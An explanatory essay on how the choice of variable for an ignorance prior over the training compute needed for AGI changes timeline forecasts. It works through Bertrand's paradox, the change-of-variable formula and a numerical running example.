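# Ignorance priors over the compute and time needed for AGI, and why they depend on the choice of variable

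## The question: how much computation would AGI take, if we knew nothing?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Developers train a modern AI system by feeding examples to a large mathematical model and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is simple arithmetic, and over the past decade more arithmetic has regularly produced more capable systems. Many forecasters therefore assume that some amount of training computation would be enough for AGI, estimate that amount, and then estimate the year in which the largest training runs will reach it.

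Nobody has measured how much computation AGI would take, and the best-known estimates start from analogies with brains and with evolution. A skeptic of these analogies may want to start instead from an ignorance prior, a probability distribution meant to express having no relevant evidence about a quantity. But there seem to be several ways to express ignorance about a quantity, and they lead to different forecasts.

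Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the number of operations used in training, and notes that regulators in the United States and the European Union use thresholds on this number to identify models that may pose large risks. Because the amounts are so large, forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. For example, 10^27 FLOP is three OOMs more than 10^24 FLOP, or a thousand times as much. The training requirement, C, is the unknown amount of training computation that would suffice for AGI. The frontier is the computation used in the largest training run so far.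 The forecaster wants to know when the frontier will reach C.

### Estimates by analogy

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report known as "biological anchors." It forecast "transformative AI," meaning AI that brings about a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, which would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, by Scott Alexander, explains the report's reasoning. One anchor is a human lifetime of learning. A brain does perhaps 10^15 FLOP per second, and childhood and adolescence last about 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Another is evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 of them alive at any moment, each doing about 10^5 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^41 FLOP. For the genome anchor, Cotra treated human DNA as a model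 with about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and estimated that training such a model on tasks with slow feedback would take about 10^33 FLOP. Three further estimates assume a neural network that does as much computation as a brain, and use earlier machine learning results to estimate how much computation training it would take. They give 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 FLOP, depending on whether the system must work for minutes, hours or years before it learns how well it did.

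The anchors span 17 OOMs. Cotra gave the three neural-network estimates a combined weight of 65 percent, the lifetime anchor 5 percent and the evolution anchor 10 percent. She combined the result with projections of cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, and arrived at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The research institute Epoch AI later built *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which the amount of computation for training and running AI determines what share of human tasks AI can do. Its documentation credits Cotra's work as an inspiration.

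Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the sharpest complaint in December 2021. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can tell this comparison is useless because we know something about how differently brains and chips use energy. But we know almost nothing about how a brain uses computation or how the first AGI will use it, and Yudkowsky argued that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." In Alexander's parody of the same mistake, a Victorian scientist observes that the Moon travels through space and forecasts space travel for the year when ships will be as large as the Moon.

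In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when he expected computers to match the processing power of a brain. Computers reached that level in 2008, slightly ahead of his schedule, but human-level AI did not follow. This is only one case, and Cotra's defenders answer that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized system but forgot the far larger amount needed to train one. That answer is only partly reassuring, because it shows that a forecaster can get both the hardware trend and the biology about right and still compare the wrong two things.

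Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made two replies. In the first, about watts, he said he would have taken an analysis of power seriously if AI had steadily improved with the power it used and no better measure were available. Those conditions roughly hold for computation. Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, added a reason to focus on computation: it has grown by many OOMs over the history of AI, while the human labor going into the field has grown by only a few. These are good reasons to express the forecast in FLOP, but much weaker reasons to think that C is anywhere near the number of FLOP in a childhood or in the history of the nematode worm.

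The other reply concedes more. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms and uses the anchors only to mark out what would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing by 2060, so it would be at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not appeared by then. Karnofsky puts the probability that it will have appeared at about 50 percent, and says anything between 25 and 75 percent would be understandable. This use of the anchors is defensible, but it leaves the forecaster with most of the original problem, because the forecast date depends on how probability is spread between the bounds, and the bounds don't settle that.

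### Ignorance in place of analogy

A forecaster who gives the anchors no weight as evidence still needs a probability distribution over C to make a forecast. A prior is the distribution someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the distribution they hold afterwards. This forecaster needs a prior that favors no value of C over any other.

Such a prior works well for a passenger who knows only that a bus will come between noon and one o'clock. An even spread gives each of the sixty minutes a probability of 1/60. This figure is a density, meaning an amount of probability per minute. Adding up the density over the first fifteen minutes gives the cumulative probability that the bus will have come by 12:15, which is 15/60, or 25 percent. If the bus has not come by then, the remaining forty-five minutes share all the probability, and the density rises from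 1/60 to 1/45 per minute. This new distribution is the posterior, and it gives the bus a one-in-three chance of coming by 12:30.

A probability density is expressed per unit, so its value changes with the unit. If a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment between twelve and one, the density is one sixtieth per minute, which is the same as one per hour. Cumulative probabilities don't depend on the unit. The chance that the bus arrives by a quarter past twelve is 25 percent whether time is measured in minutes or hours. The cumulative probability is what matters for a forecast, since "AGI by 2040" covers all the time up to that date.

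Ignorance seems easy to express in the bus example because everyone measures a wait with the same variable, even if they use different units. Suppose instead that all we know about a number is that it lies between 1 and 10,000. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the numbers themselves puts about 1 percent on its being below 100. Someone else notices that the range covers four OOMs (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), gives each OOM a quarter of the probability, and so puts 50 percent on its being below 100. Both would say they have no idea what the number is, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake. They disagree because one used the number and the other its logarithm, and a spread that is even in one of these variables is uneven in the other. A change of unit, as from minutes to hours, would not cause this disagreement. Philosophers have known about the problem since the nineteenth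 century, in a geometrical form called Bertrand's paradox.

C poses the same problem. We can spread the probability over FLOP, over powers of ten of FLOP, or over calendar years without using C. The choice of variable changed the answer from 1 percent to 50 percent when the range was 1 to 10,000, and estimates of C cover a far wider range.

### The frontier in late 2026

The other half of the forecast, how fast frontier training computation grows, rests on better evidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

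The amount of computation used in the largest training runs is harder to establish than its growth rate, because the large companies do not publish details of their training. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives estimates for OpenAI's models: 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1 in 2018, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A summary by Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures for the frontier differ by a factor of two, or about 0.3 OOMs, which hardly matters next to the 17 OOMs between Cotra's anchors. GPT-4 took about twenty times the computation of Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime estimate, and it was not AGI.

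The most capable model need not come from the largest training run. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, citing *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the count includes the later stages of training, and some of these models advanced the state of the art. So a developer with better methods can do more with a tenth of the computation, and C depends on the methods available at a given time.

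People also disagree about whether a training run has already reached C. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which is a lower bar than doing virtually every cognitive task. *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to call the model AGI. If Brockman is right even on the stricter definition, C was at most about 10^27 FLOP and there is nothing left to forecast. An ignorance prior over C is therefore of interest only if we assume that no training run so far has used enough computation.

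### A running example

To compare priors, we hold everything else fixed. We assume that C lies between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP, a range of 14 OOMs, and that the frontier stands at 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and grows tenfold every two years. We chose these round numbers to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has proposed them as best estimates.

They are not arbitrary either. The lower end is the present frontier, which assumes that existing runs have fallen short. The upper end is Cotra's figure for evolution, an analogy used here only as an upper limit, with no suggestion that C is likely to be near it. The growth rate, half an OOM a year, is slower than the 0.7 that Epoch AI measures. At the measured rate, the frontier would cross the whole range in 20 years rather than the example's 28. Some slowing is plausible, because the leading laboratories have been expanding faster than the world's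 stock of AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold a much larger share of that stock, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 0.4 OOMs a year. Bhatia's figures for OpenAI also fit the slower pace. They show a nearly fiftyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, over about three and a half years, which is a little under half an OOM a year.

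After t years the frontier in the example stands at 10^(27 + t/2) FLOP. If AGI arrives as soon as the frontier reaches C, and if one leaves aside the better algorithms that would lower C along the way, then

probability of AGI within t years = probability that C is at most 10^(27 + t/2).

The right-hand side is a cumulative probability, which we get from the prior over C. The frontier reaches 10^32 FLOP after ten years, so a forecaster who puts 30 percent on C being at most 10^32 also puts 30 percent on AGI within ten years. If the frontier reaches 10^28 after two years and there is still no AGI, the forecaster updates as in the bus stop example, ruling out values of C below 10^28 and spreading their probability over the higher values in proportion to what each already had.

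## The principle of indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference gives possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to choose between them. A passenger applies it by assigning the same chance to the bus arriving in each minute between noon and one o'clock. Laplace made the principle the foundation of the theory of chance in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. To find the probability of an event, he wrote, we should break the situation down into equally possible cases, "such as we may be equally undecided about," and divide the number of cases in which the event happens by the total number of cases. Two coin throws have four cases: heads twice, heads then tails, tails then heads, and tails twice. Three include a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

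Someone could also list three cases: heads on the first throw, heads only on the second, and no heads at all. Treating these as equally possible would give 2/3, which is wrong because "heads on the first throw" covers two of Laplace's four cases. This mistake is easy to spot, but Laplace knew that others would not be, and he called judging how possible the cases are "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance."

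Jacob Bernoulli used the rule before Laplace, but neither named it. Johannes von Kries later called it the principle of insufficient reason. The economist John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he also criticized it.

### Why the principle works for a die

If we know of no relevant difference between the six faces of a die, we give each a probability of 1/6 of landing on top. Renumbering the faces doesn't change this, since the probabilities are all equal. The faces are the natural cases to count. If we instead counted "six" and "not six" as the two cases, each would get a probability of 1/2, even though "not six" consists of five outcomes of the same kind as "six."

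As Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*, we also know that people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, so that every face has the same probability. This knowledge partly justifies the equal probabilities that the principle of indifference seems to justify on its own.

A quantity that can take any value in a range has infinitely many possible values, so an even spread gives each exact value a probability of zero. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel explains that the principle must instead give equal probability to ranges of equal size. For a number between 2 and 4, equal size seems to mean equal length, so the range from 2 to 2.5 gets a quarter of the probability. But before we can apply the principle, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to each range.

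### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem in which several measures look equally natural. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. If we draw a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

Let the circle have a radius of 1, so that each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the center. Chords closer to the center are longer, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance from the center, d, is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three ways to find the probability of this.

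One way to choose a chord at random is to fix one end and let the other be equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the fixed end, its corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Another is to choose the chord's distance from the center. The circle looks the same from every direction, so we need only consider chords that run in one direction. Each crosses the same diameter at right angles, at some distance d between 0 and 1 from the center. If d is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the probability that it is less than 1/2 is 1/2.

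We can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has its midpoint there. Every point except the center is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than the side if the point falls within a concentric circle of radius 1/2. This smaller circle has an area of π/4 and the whole circle an area of π, so the probability is 1/4.

The three answers differ because each method spreads probability evenly over a different function of d. Choosing the distance spreads it evenly over d itself. Choosing the midpoint spreads it evenly over d², because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. The chord is longer than the side when d², which lies between 0 and 1, is less than 1/4. Choosing the ends spreads probability evenly over φ, which is half the angle between the lines from the center to the two ends. This angle φ lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and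 d = cos φ. The chord is longer than the side when φ is more than 60 degrees, which covers 30 of the 90 degrees.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that indifference about the chord requires only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle. It proves that distributions meeting this requirement can make the probability of a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle any number from 0 to 1.

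Franz Brentano argued in manuscripts of 1915 and 1917 that only the midpoint answer is right, and he multiplied the probabilities from the other two methods by correction factors to make them match it. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, found that the factor Brentano used for the distance method would turn the answer for random ends into 1/7. Shackel thinks we should discard the midpoint answer instead, because all diameters share one midpoint and so have a total probability of zero. This is a weak reason, since exact diameters also have a probability of zero when we choose a random distance or random ends.

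### Cubes, wine and water

Bertrand's chord problem involves geometry that has no counterpart in a forecast of the training requirement, C. Simpler examples are closer to C because they involve a single unknown number that can be described in more than one way.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference* (1989), imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 centimeters long. If we spread probability evenly over edge lengths, the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 centimeter is 1/2. But we could also describe the cubes by the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimeters. A cube with a 1-centimeter edge has a face of 1 square centimeter, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cubic centimeters, so an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. By spreading probability evenly over higher powers of the edge length, we could make the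 answer as small as we liked.

In an older puzzle about wine and water, it is harder to single out one quantity as basic than it is with length, area and volume, where length might seem basic and the other two derived from it. A glass holds a mixture that is between one quarter and three quarters wine. What is the probability that it contains at most twice as much wine as water?

The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. If we spread probability evenly over this ratio, the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water is (2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 5/8, or 62.5 percent. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, and there is at most twice as much wine as water when this ratio is at least 1/2. An even spread over this ratio therefore gives (3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 15/16, or about 94 percent. Neither ratio seems more basic, since swapping the words "wine" and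 "water" turns one into the other. An even spread over the share of the glass that is wine gives a third answer, 5/6, or about 83 percent.

Keynes made the same objection in 1921 using specific volume, which is the volume of a unit of mass, and physical density, which is the mass of a unit of volume. Each is 1 divided by the other, and Keynes described them as "alternative methods of measuring the same objective quantity." If specific volume lies between 1 and 3, physical density lies between 1/3 and 1. An even spread over specific volume gives a 25 percent probability that it is below 1.5. A specific volume below 1.5 means a physical density above 2/3, and an even spread over physical density gives this a probability of 50 percent.

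### The change-of-variable formula

A single formula covers all these cases. Suppose that x has a probability density p(x), and that y is a one-to-one function of x, so that each value of x goes with exactly one value of y. A very short range of x, of length dx, then matches a very short range of y, of length dy. The unknown lies in one range exactly when it lies in the other, so both must have the same probability. Writing q(y) for the density of y, we get

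q(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|.

The factor |dx/dy| is how much x changes per unit change in y. The absolute value keeps it positive when y falls as x rises. If p is flat, then q is flat only when this factor is constant, which means that y = ax + b for constants a and b. Converting minutes to hours has this form, so a flat prior stays flat when the unit changes, but not when x is squared or replaced by its logarithm.

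For the cubes, a flat density over edge lengths is p(x) = 1/2 between 0 and 2. If y = x², then x = √y and dx/dy = 1/(2√y), so

q(y) = 1/(4√y), for y between 0 and 4.

The probability density is 1.25 at an area of 0.04 square centimeters but only 0.125 at an area of 4, and half of the probability lies in the lowest quarter of the range. Someone who claims no opinion about edge lengths is therefore committed to the view that areas are probably small.

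Logarithms have a stronger effect. For a number between 1 and 10,000, a flat density is p(x) = 1/9,999. Let y = log₁₀ x, which runs from 0 to 4. Then x = 10^y and dx/dy is about 2.3 × 10^y, so

q(y) ≈ 2.3 × 10^y / 9,999.

This density grows tenfold whenever y increases by 1, so someone with a flat density over the number is nearly sure of its order of magnitude. The top order of magnitude, from 1,000 to 10,000, gets 90 percent of the probability, and the bottom one, from 1 to 10, gets 0.09 percent.

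Sometimes the evidence is strong enough that the choice of variable does not matter. As van Fraassen recounts, Daniel Bernoulli argued in a 1734 prize essay that chance could not explain why all six known planets orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator. Spreading probability evenly over angles from 0 to 90 degrees gives each planet a probability of 1/12 of doing so, and all six a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If Bernoulli had instead spread it evenly over the possible directions of a line perpendicular to the orbit, the probability would have been about 1/117 for each planet and about 4 in 10 trillion for all six. The two results differ by a factor of almost a million, but both make chance a very implausible explanation. A forecast of C made from ignorance consists only of the prior, so it has no evidence to outweigh the choice of variable.

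### The argument, premise by premise

The examples support a general argument against the principle:

1. If we know nothing about x except its range, we know nothing about any one-to-one function of x except its range.
2. If we know nothing about a quantity except its range, we should give it a flat density over that range.
3. No density for x is also flat for every one-to-one function of x.

Together, these imply that the principle assigns contradictory probabilities to the same event. Shackel explains that this is a paradox, and not just a refutation, because the principle looks necessarily true. It makes no sense for events to have different probabilities if we have no reason to distinguish them. Yet applying the principle to the chord implies that 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4.

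The claim that no density stays flat follows from the change-of-variable formula, so the dispute is about the other two premises. Objective Bayesians, who think that a person's information determines which distribution it is rational to hold, mostly deny that ignorance about x extends to every function of x. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that the symmetries of a problem determine which distribution to use, and that the answer to the chord problem is 1/2. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the answer still depends on how we select the chords. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, also deny that ignorance carries over from one description to another. They interpret the paradox as a proof that labelling invariance, roughly the requirement that probabilities stay the same when we relabel the possible outcomes,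 fails.

Some objective Bayesians replace the principle of indifference with the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2020) argues that this doesn't solve the chord problem. For a continuous quantity, the most spread-out distribution depends on the measure we use.

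Other schools deny that ignorance calls for a flat density. Frequentists define probability by how often something happens, so they don't derive it from ignorance. Subjective Bayesians allow any distribution that obeys the rules of probability. Van Fraassen thinks it is now settled that no principle of logic can single out one distribution. Supporters of imprecise probability represent ignorance by a set of distributions. In a 2024 book, also titled *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel keeps the principle but limits its scope with a more general principle about knowledge.

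Bertrand concluded that the principle fails when there are infinitely many possibilities. But even a finite list of outcomes may not be the right list to use, as *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out. A training run consists of a whole number of operations, so if C is at most 10^41 FLOP, it has at most 10^41 possible values, and we could give each the same probability. We could instead give the same probability to each of the 14 orders of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^41. That list is also finite, but it gives a very different prior.

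### Is Bertrand's question merely ambiguous?

The philosopher Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand's question was ambiguous. It asks about a chord drawn "at random" without specifying a procedure, and a chord can be generated from points on the circle, outside it or inside it. Marinoff distinguished seven versions of the question and allowed that there might be infinitely many. The principle gives a consistent answer to each version, so he saw no contradiction.

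Buffon's needle problem, a famous success of the principle, fits this view. In the eighteenth century, Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon asked how likely a needle is to cross a line when dropped on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If the needle's angle and its distance from the nearest line are independent and both have flat densities, the probability is 1/π, or about 32 percent. Van Fraassen reports that experiments agree very well with this result. They agree because dropping a needle from a height spreads its angle and distance about evenly. When we know the procedure, we can often tell which variables to use.

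Shackel thinks that Marinoff has avoided the problem. "What is the weight of Fred?" has no answer until we know which Fred the speaker means, because there is no such thing as Fred in general. But "How do I get to the river bank?" is a clear question even if several roads lead there. Shackel considers Bertrand's question clear in this way, since we can ask about random choice in general. We don't know the method of choosing, but the principle is meant to tell us what to believe when we don't know things. Shackel also cites van Fraassen's objection that if someone has to tell us which variable to spread probability evenly over, we no longer need the principle. Marinoff can answer, as Shackel admits, that spreading probability evenly over a given variable still uses the principle, but this use is much narrower than the one Laplace had in mind.

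A defender could try applying the principle to the methods themselves. Giving Bertrand's three methods equal weight produces an average probability of 13/36, or about 36 percent. But there are infinitely many methods, and spreading probability evenly over them requires a measure on the set of methods. Shackel finds no natural measure there either. Bertrand's paradox therefore arises again for the methods, and would arise once more if we tried to spread probability over the possible measures.

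Marinoff's answer is hard to apply to C, even if he is right about chords. A chord can be drawn by a specific random procedure, such as throwing straws at a circle. But C is a fact about how much computation AGI takes with the methods available, so there is no random procedure to specify. The missing information would have to be some knowledge of what makes C large or small, which a forecaster starting from ignorance does not have.

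### Averaging over every method

In a 2014 reply, Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi defended averaging over methods. They split Bertrand's question into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to say what object we are throwing. It could be a stick that lands across the circle, two pebbles that land on its edge, or one pebble that lands inside it and marks the chord's midpoint. The object determines the variables. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means when we know the object but not how someone throws it.

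Their solution to the hard problem is to average over all the ways of throwing. They divide the variable's range into cells of equal length and average every distribution that is flat over some of the cells and zero on the rest. With two cells, there are three such distributions, one on the left cell, one on the right, and one spread over both. They give the left cell probabilities of 1, 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/2. The average density is flat for any number of cells. The stick then gives Bertrand's answer of 1/2, the two pebbles give 1/3, and the single pebble gives 1/4.

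Shackel objects in a 2024 book that there are many ways to weight the distributions in this average, with no reason to choose one. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, answers with a theorem that all weightings that stay the same when we shuffle cells of equal length give the same flat average. We therefore don't have to choose among these weightings, and Shackel's regress stops after one step.

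But someone still has to decide which cells are equal, and a second theorem in the same paper shows that averaging cannot settle this. No distribution stays the same both when we shuffle equal cells and when we stretch some parts of the range and shrink others. On a range from 0 to 2, for example, a distribution must be flat to stay the same under shuffling, with half of its probability between 0 and 1. If we then shrink that part of the range to fit between 0 and 1/2, and stretch the rest to fill the gap, half of the probability lies between 0 and 1/2, where a flat distribution would put only a quarter. Sassoli de Bianchi therefore concedes to Shackel that the principle of indifference cannot supply its own notion of size, and takes that notion from the physics of the stick or the pebbles.

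A forecaster could average over all possible priors for C in the same way. The average would be spread evenly over FLOP if each cell contained the same number of FLOP, and evenly over orders of magnitude if each cell covered one order of magnitude. No stick or pebble determines the cells here, so the forecaster has to choose them, and that choice determines the average.

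## Four even spreads over the same unknown amount of computation

In the running example, the training requirement, C, lies between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP. A forecaster who wants to spread probability evenly over this range has at least four variables to choose from: C, log C, 1/C and log log C.

The most literal choice is to spread probability evenly over C itself, the number of operations. Any two equally wide intervals of FLOP within the range then have equal probability. For example, the interval from 10^40 to 2 × 10^40 has the same probability as the one from 2 × 10^40 to 3 × 10^40.

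A forecaster who thinks in powers of ten will spread probability evenly over log C, which runs from 27 to 41. Each of the 14 OOMs then gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7 percent. This is called a log-uniform prior.

The variable 1/C measures efficiency, or how many AGIs developers could train per unit of computation. People often use either a quantity or its inverse to measure the same thing. For example, American drivers measure fuel use in miles per gallon, while German drivers use liters per 100 kilometers. With 10^41 FLOP as the unit of computation, one unit would train one AGI if C is at the top of the range and 10^14 AGIs if C is at the bottom. An even spread over 1/C treats every figure between 1 and 10^14 as equally likely.

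The last variable, log log C, is the logarithm of C's exponent. Suppose we know only that a number lies between 10^10 and 10^1000. An even spread over its logarithm gives a 91 percent probability that the number is above 10^100. Someone who finds that too confident can spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the exponent instead, which lowers the figure to 50 percent. C's exponent runs from 27 to 41, so the logarithm of the exponent runs from about 1.43 to 1.61.

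### One formula for three of the priors

If a variable y has a flat density, the change-of-variable formula makes the density of C proportional to |dy/dC|, the rate at which y changes as C increases. This rate is constant when y is C, proportional to 1/C when y is log C, and proportional to 1/C² when y is 1/C. All three densities have the form

p(C) ∝ C^(−k),

with k = 0 for an even spread over C, k = 1 for log C, and k = 2 for 1/C.

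Moving up by one OOM divides the density by 10^k, but the new OOM is ten times as wide, so its probability is 10^(1−k) times that of the OOM below. Each OOM is therefore ten times as probable as the one below it when k = 0, equally probable when k = 1, and a tenth as probable when k = 2.

Because y has a flat density, the probability that C is at most some value c is just the share of y's range that we cover in going from the bottom of C's range to c. Writing L for 10^27 and H for 10^41, this gives

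k = 0: P(C ≤ c) = (c − L) / (H − L)

k = 1: P(C ≤ c) = (log c − log L) / (log H − log L)

k = 2: P(C ≤ c) = (1/L − 1/c) / (1/L − 1/H).

The even spread over log log C falls outside this family. Its density is proportional to 1/(C log C), and its cumulative probability is

P(C ≤ c) = (log log c − log log L) / (log log H − log log L).

Since log C rises only from 27 to 41, dividing by it makes little difference, and this prior stays close to the log-uniform one. The lowest order of magnitude gets 8.7 percent of the probability and the highest gets 5.9 percent.

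### The results

In the example, AGI arrives within ten years only if C is at most 10^32 FLOP. With an even spread over C, the probability of this is (10^32 − 10^27) / (10^41 − 10^27), or about 10^−9. With an even spread over log C, it is 5/14, or about 0.36. With an even spread over 1/C, it is (10^−27 − 10^−32) / (10^−27 − 10^−41), or about 0.99999. With an even spread over log log C, it is log(32/27) / log(41/27), or about 0.41.

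The median is the value of C at which y is halfway through its range. For an even spread over C, the median is the ordinary average of L and H. For log C, it is their geometric mean, √(LH). For 1/C, it is their harmonic mean, 2 / (1/L + 1/H), which is almost exactly 2L because 1/H is so small compared with 1/L. For log log C, the median exponent is the geometric mean of 27 and 41, about 33.3. The frontier reaches 10^x FLOP after 2(x − 27) years, so each median can be converted to a waiting time.

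| Even spread over | Density of C proportional to | Probability of AGI within ten years | Median C (FLOP) | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | constant | about 1 in a billion | 5 × 10^40 | about 27 years |
| log C | 1/C | 36% | 10^34 | 14 years |
| 1/C | 1/C² | 99.999% | 2 × 10^27 | about 7 months |
| log log C | 1/(C log C) | 41% | about 10^33.3 | about 12.5 years |

All four forecasters accept the same range and the same growth in computation, and none of them has any evidence about where C lies in that range.

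### Near-certainty at either end

An even spread over C puts 90 percent of the probability in the top OOM and 99 percent in the top two. The frontier crosses those two OOMs between late 2050 and late 2054, so a forecaster who claims to know nothing about C is 99 percent sure that AGI will arrive in those four years.

The same forecaster must also regard any progress before then as almost irrelevant. GPT-6 Astra took over 50 million times as much computation to train as GPT-1 did in 2018, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Another increase of that size would take the frontier from 10^27 to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. An even spread over C gives a one-in-two-million chance that this would be enough for AGI.

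An even spread over 1/C has the opposite effect. It puts 90 percent of the probability in the lowest OOM, so AGI is 90 percent likely within two years. Half of the probability lies below 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so one doubling of the frontier, which takes about seven months, has a 50 percent chance of being enough. If it isn't enough, the new median is twice the new frontier, so the median time to AGI is again about seven months. This continues until the frontier gets close to the upper limit.

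History counts heavily against this prior. Suppose a forecaster had adopted it in 2018, with the computation used for GPT-1 as the lower limit and 10^41 FLOP as the upper limit. The running example assumes that C is above today's frontier, and the forecaster would have given that a probability of about one in 50 million. A log-uniform prior over the same range would have given it 64 percent, and an even spread over C almost 100 percent, so history does little to distinguish between those two priors.

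The priors for C and 1/C are mirror images, as in the puzzle about wine and water. If we measure C in units of 10^34 FLOP, both C and 1/C run from 10^−7 to 10^7. The upper limit is therefore 10^14 times the lower one, compared with only nine times in the puzzle, so a forecaster who switches from an even spread over C to one over 1/C goes from being nearly certain that AGI is decades away to being nearly certain that it is imminent.

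Neither of these looks like ignorance to someone who thinks in orders of magnitude. But someone who thinks in FLOP could complain that the log-uniform forecaster is 93 percent sure that C is in the lowest tenth of its range, below 10^40. Someone who thinks in AGIs per unit of computation could object that the same forecaster is just as sure that this quantity is in the lowest tenth of its own range. Each prior looks like a strong opinion when we describe it in another prior's variable, so choosing log C requires a further reason to think that orders of magnitude are the right scale.

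### Less extreme choices of variable

The problem remains even if we rule out C and 1/C as extreme, because k can take any value, and other variables that AI researchers use give values between 0 and 2.

One such variable is the size of the model, measured in parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If developers increase both in proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so an even spread over the number of parameters AGI needs is an even spread over √C, for which k = 1/2. It gives a 0.003 percent probability of AGI within ten years and a median wait of about 27 years, nearly the same as for C itself.

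Another is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan calls it "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. A forecaster could therefore reasonably spread probability evenly over the loss needed for AGI.

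Loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so that ten times the computation reduces it by 11 percent. An even spread over loss then has k = 1.05, close to the log-uniform prior's k = 1. But the spread over loss gives a 55 percent probability of AGI within ten years, compared with 36 percent under the log-uniform prior, and a median wait of about 9 years instead of 14. The two priors differ only slightly over one OOM, but the difference compounds over 14 OOMs.

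### A bell curve over the orders of magnitude

Forecasters who want to spread probability over many OOMs often use a log-normal distribution, in which log C follows a bell curve. The curve's center is the most likely value of log C, and its standard deviation measures its width. About 68 percent of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the center.

In the discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, the forecaster describes a distribution of this kind, centered on about 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. These amounts are for 2023 algorithms, so better algorithms would reduce the physical computation needed.

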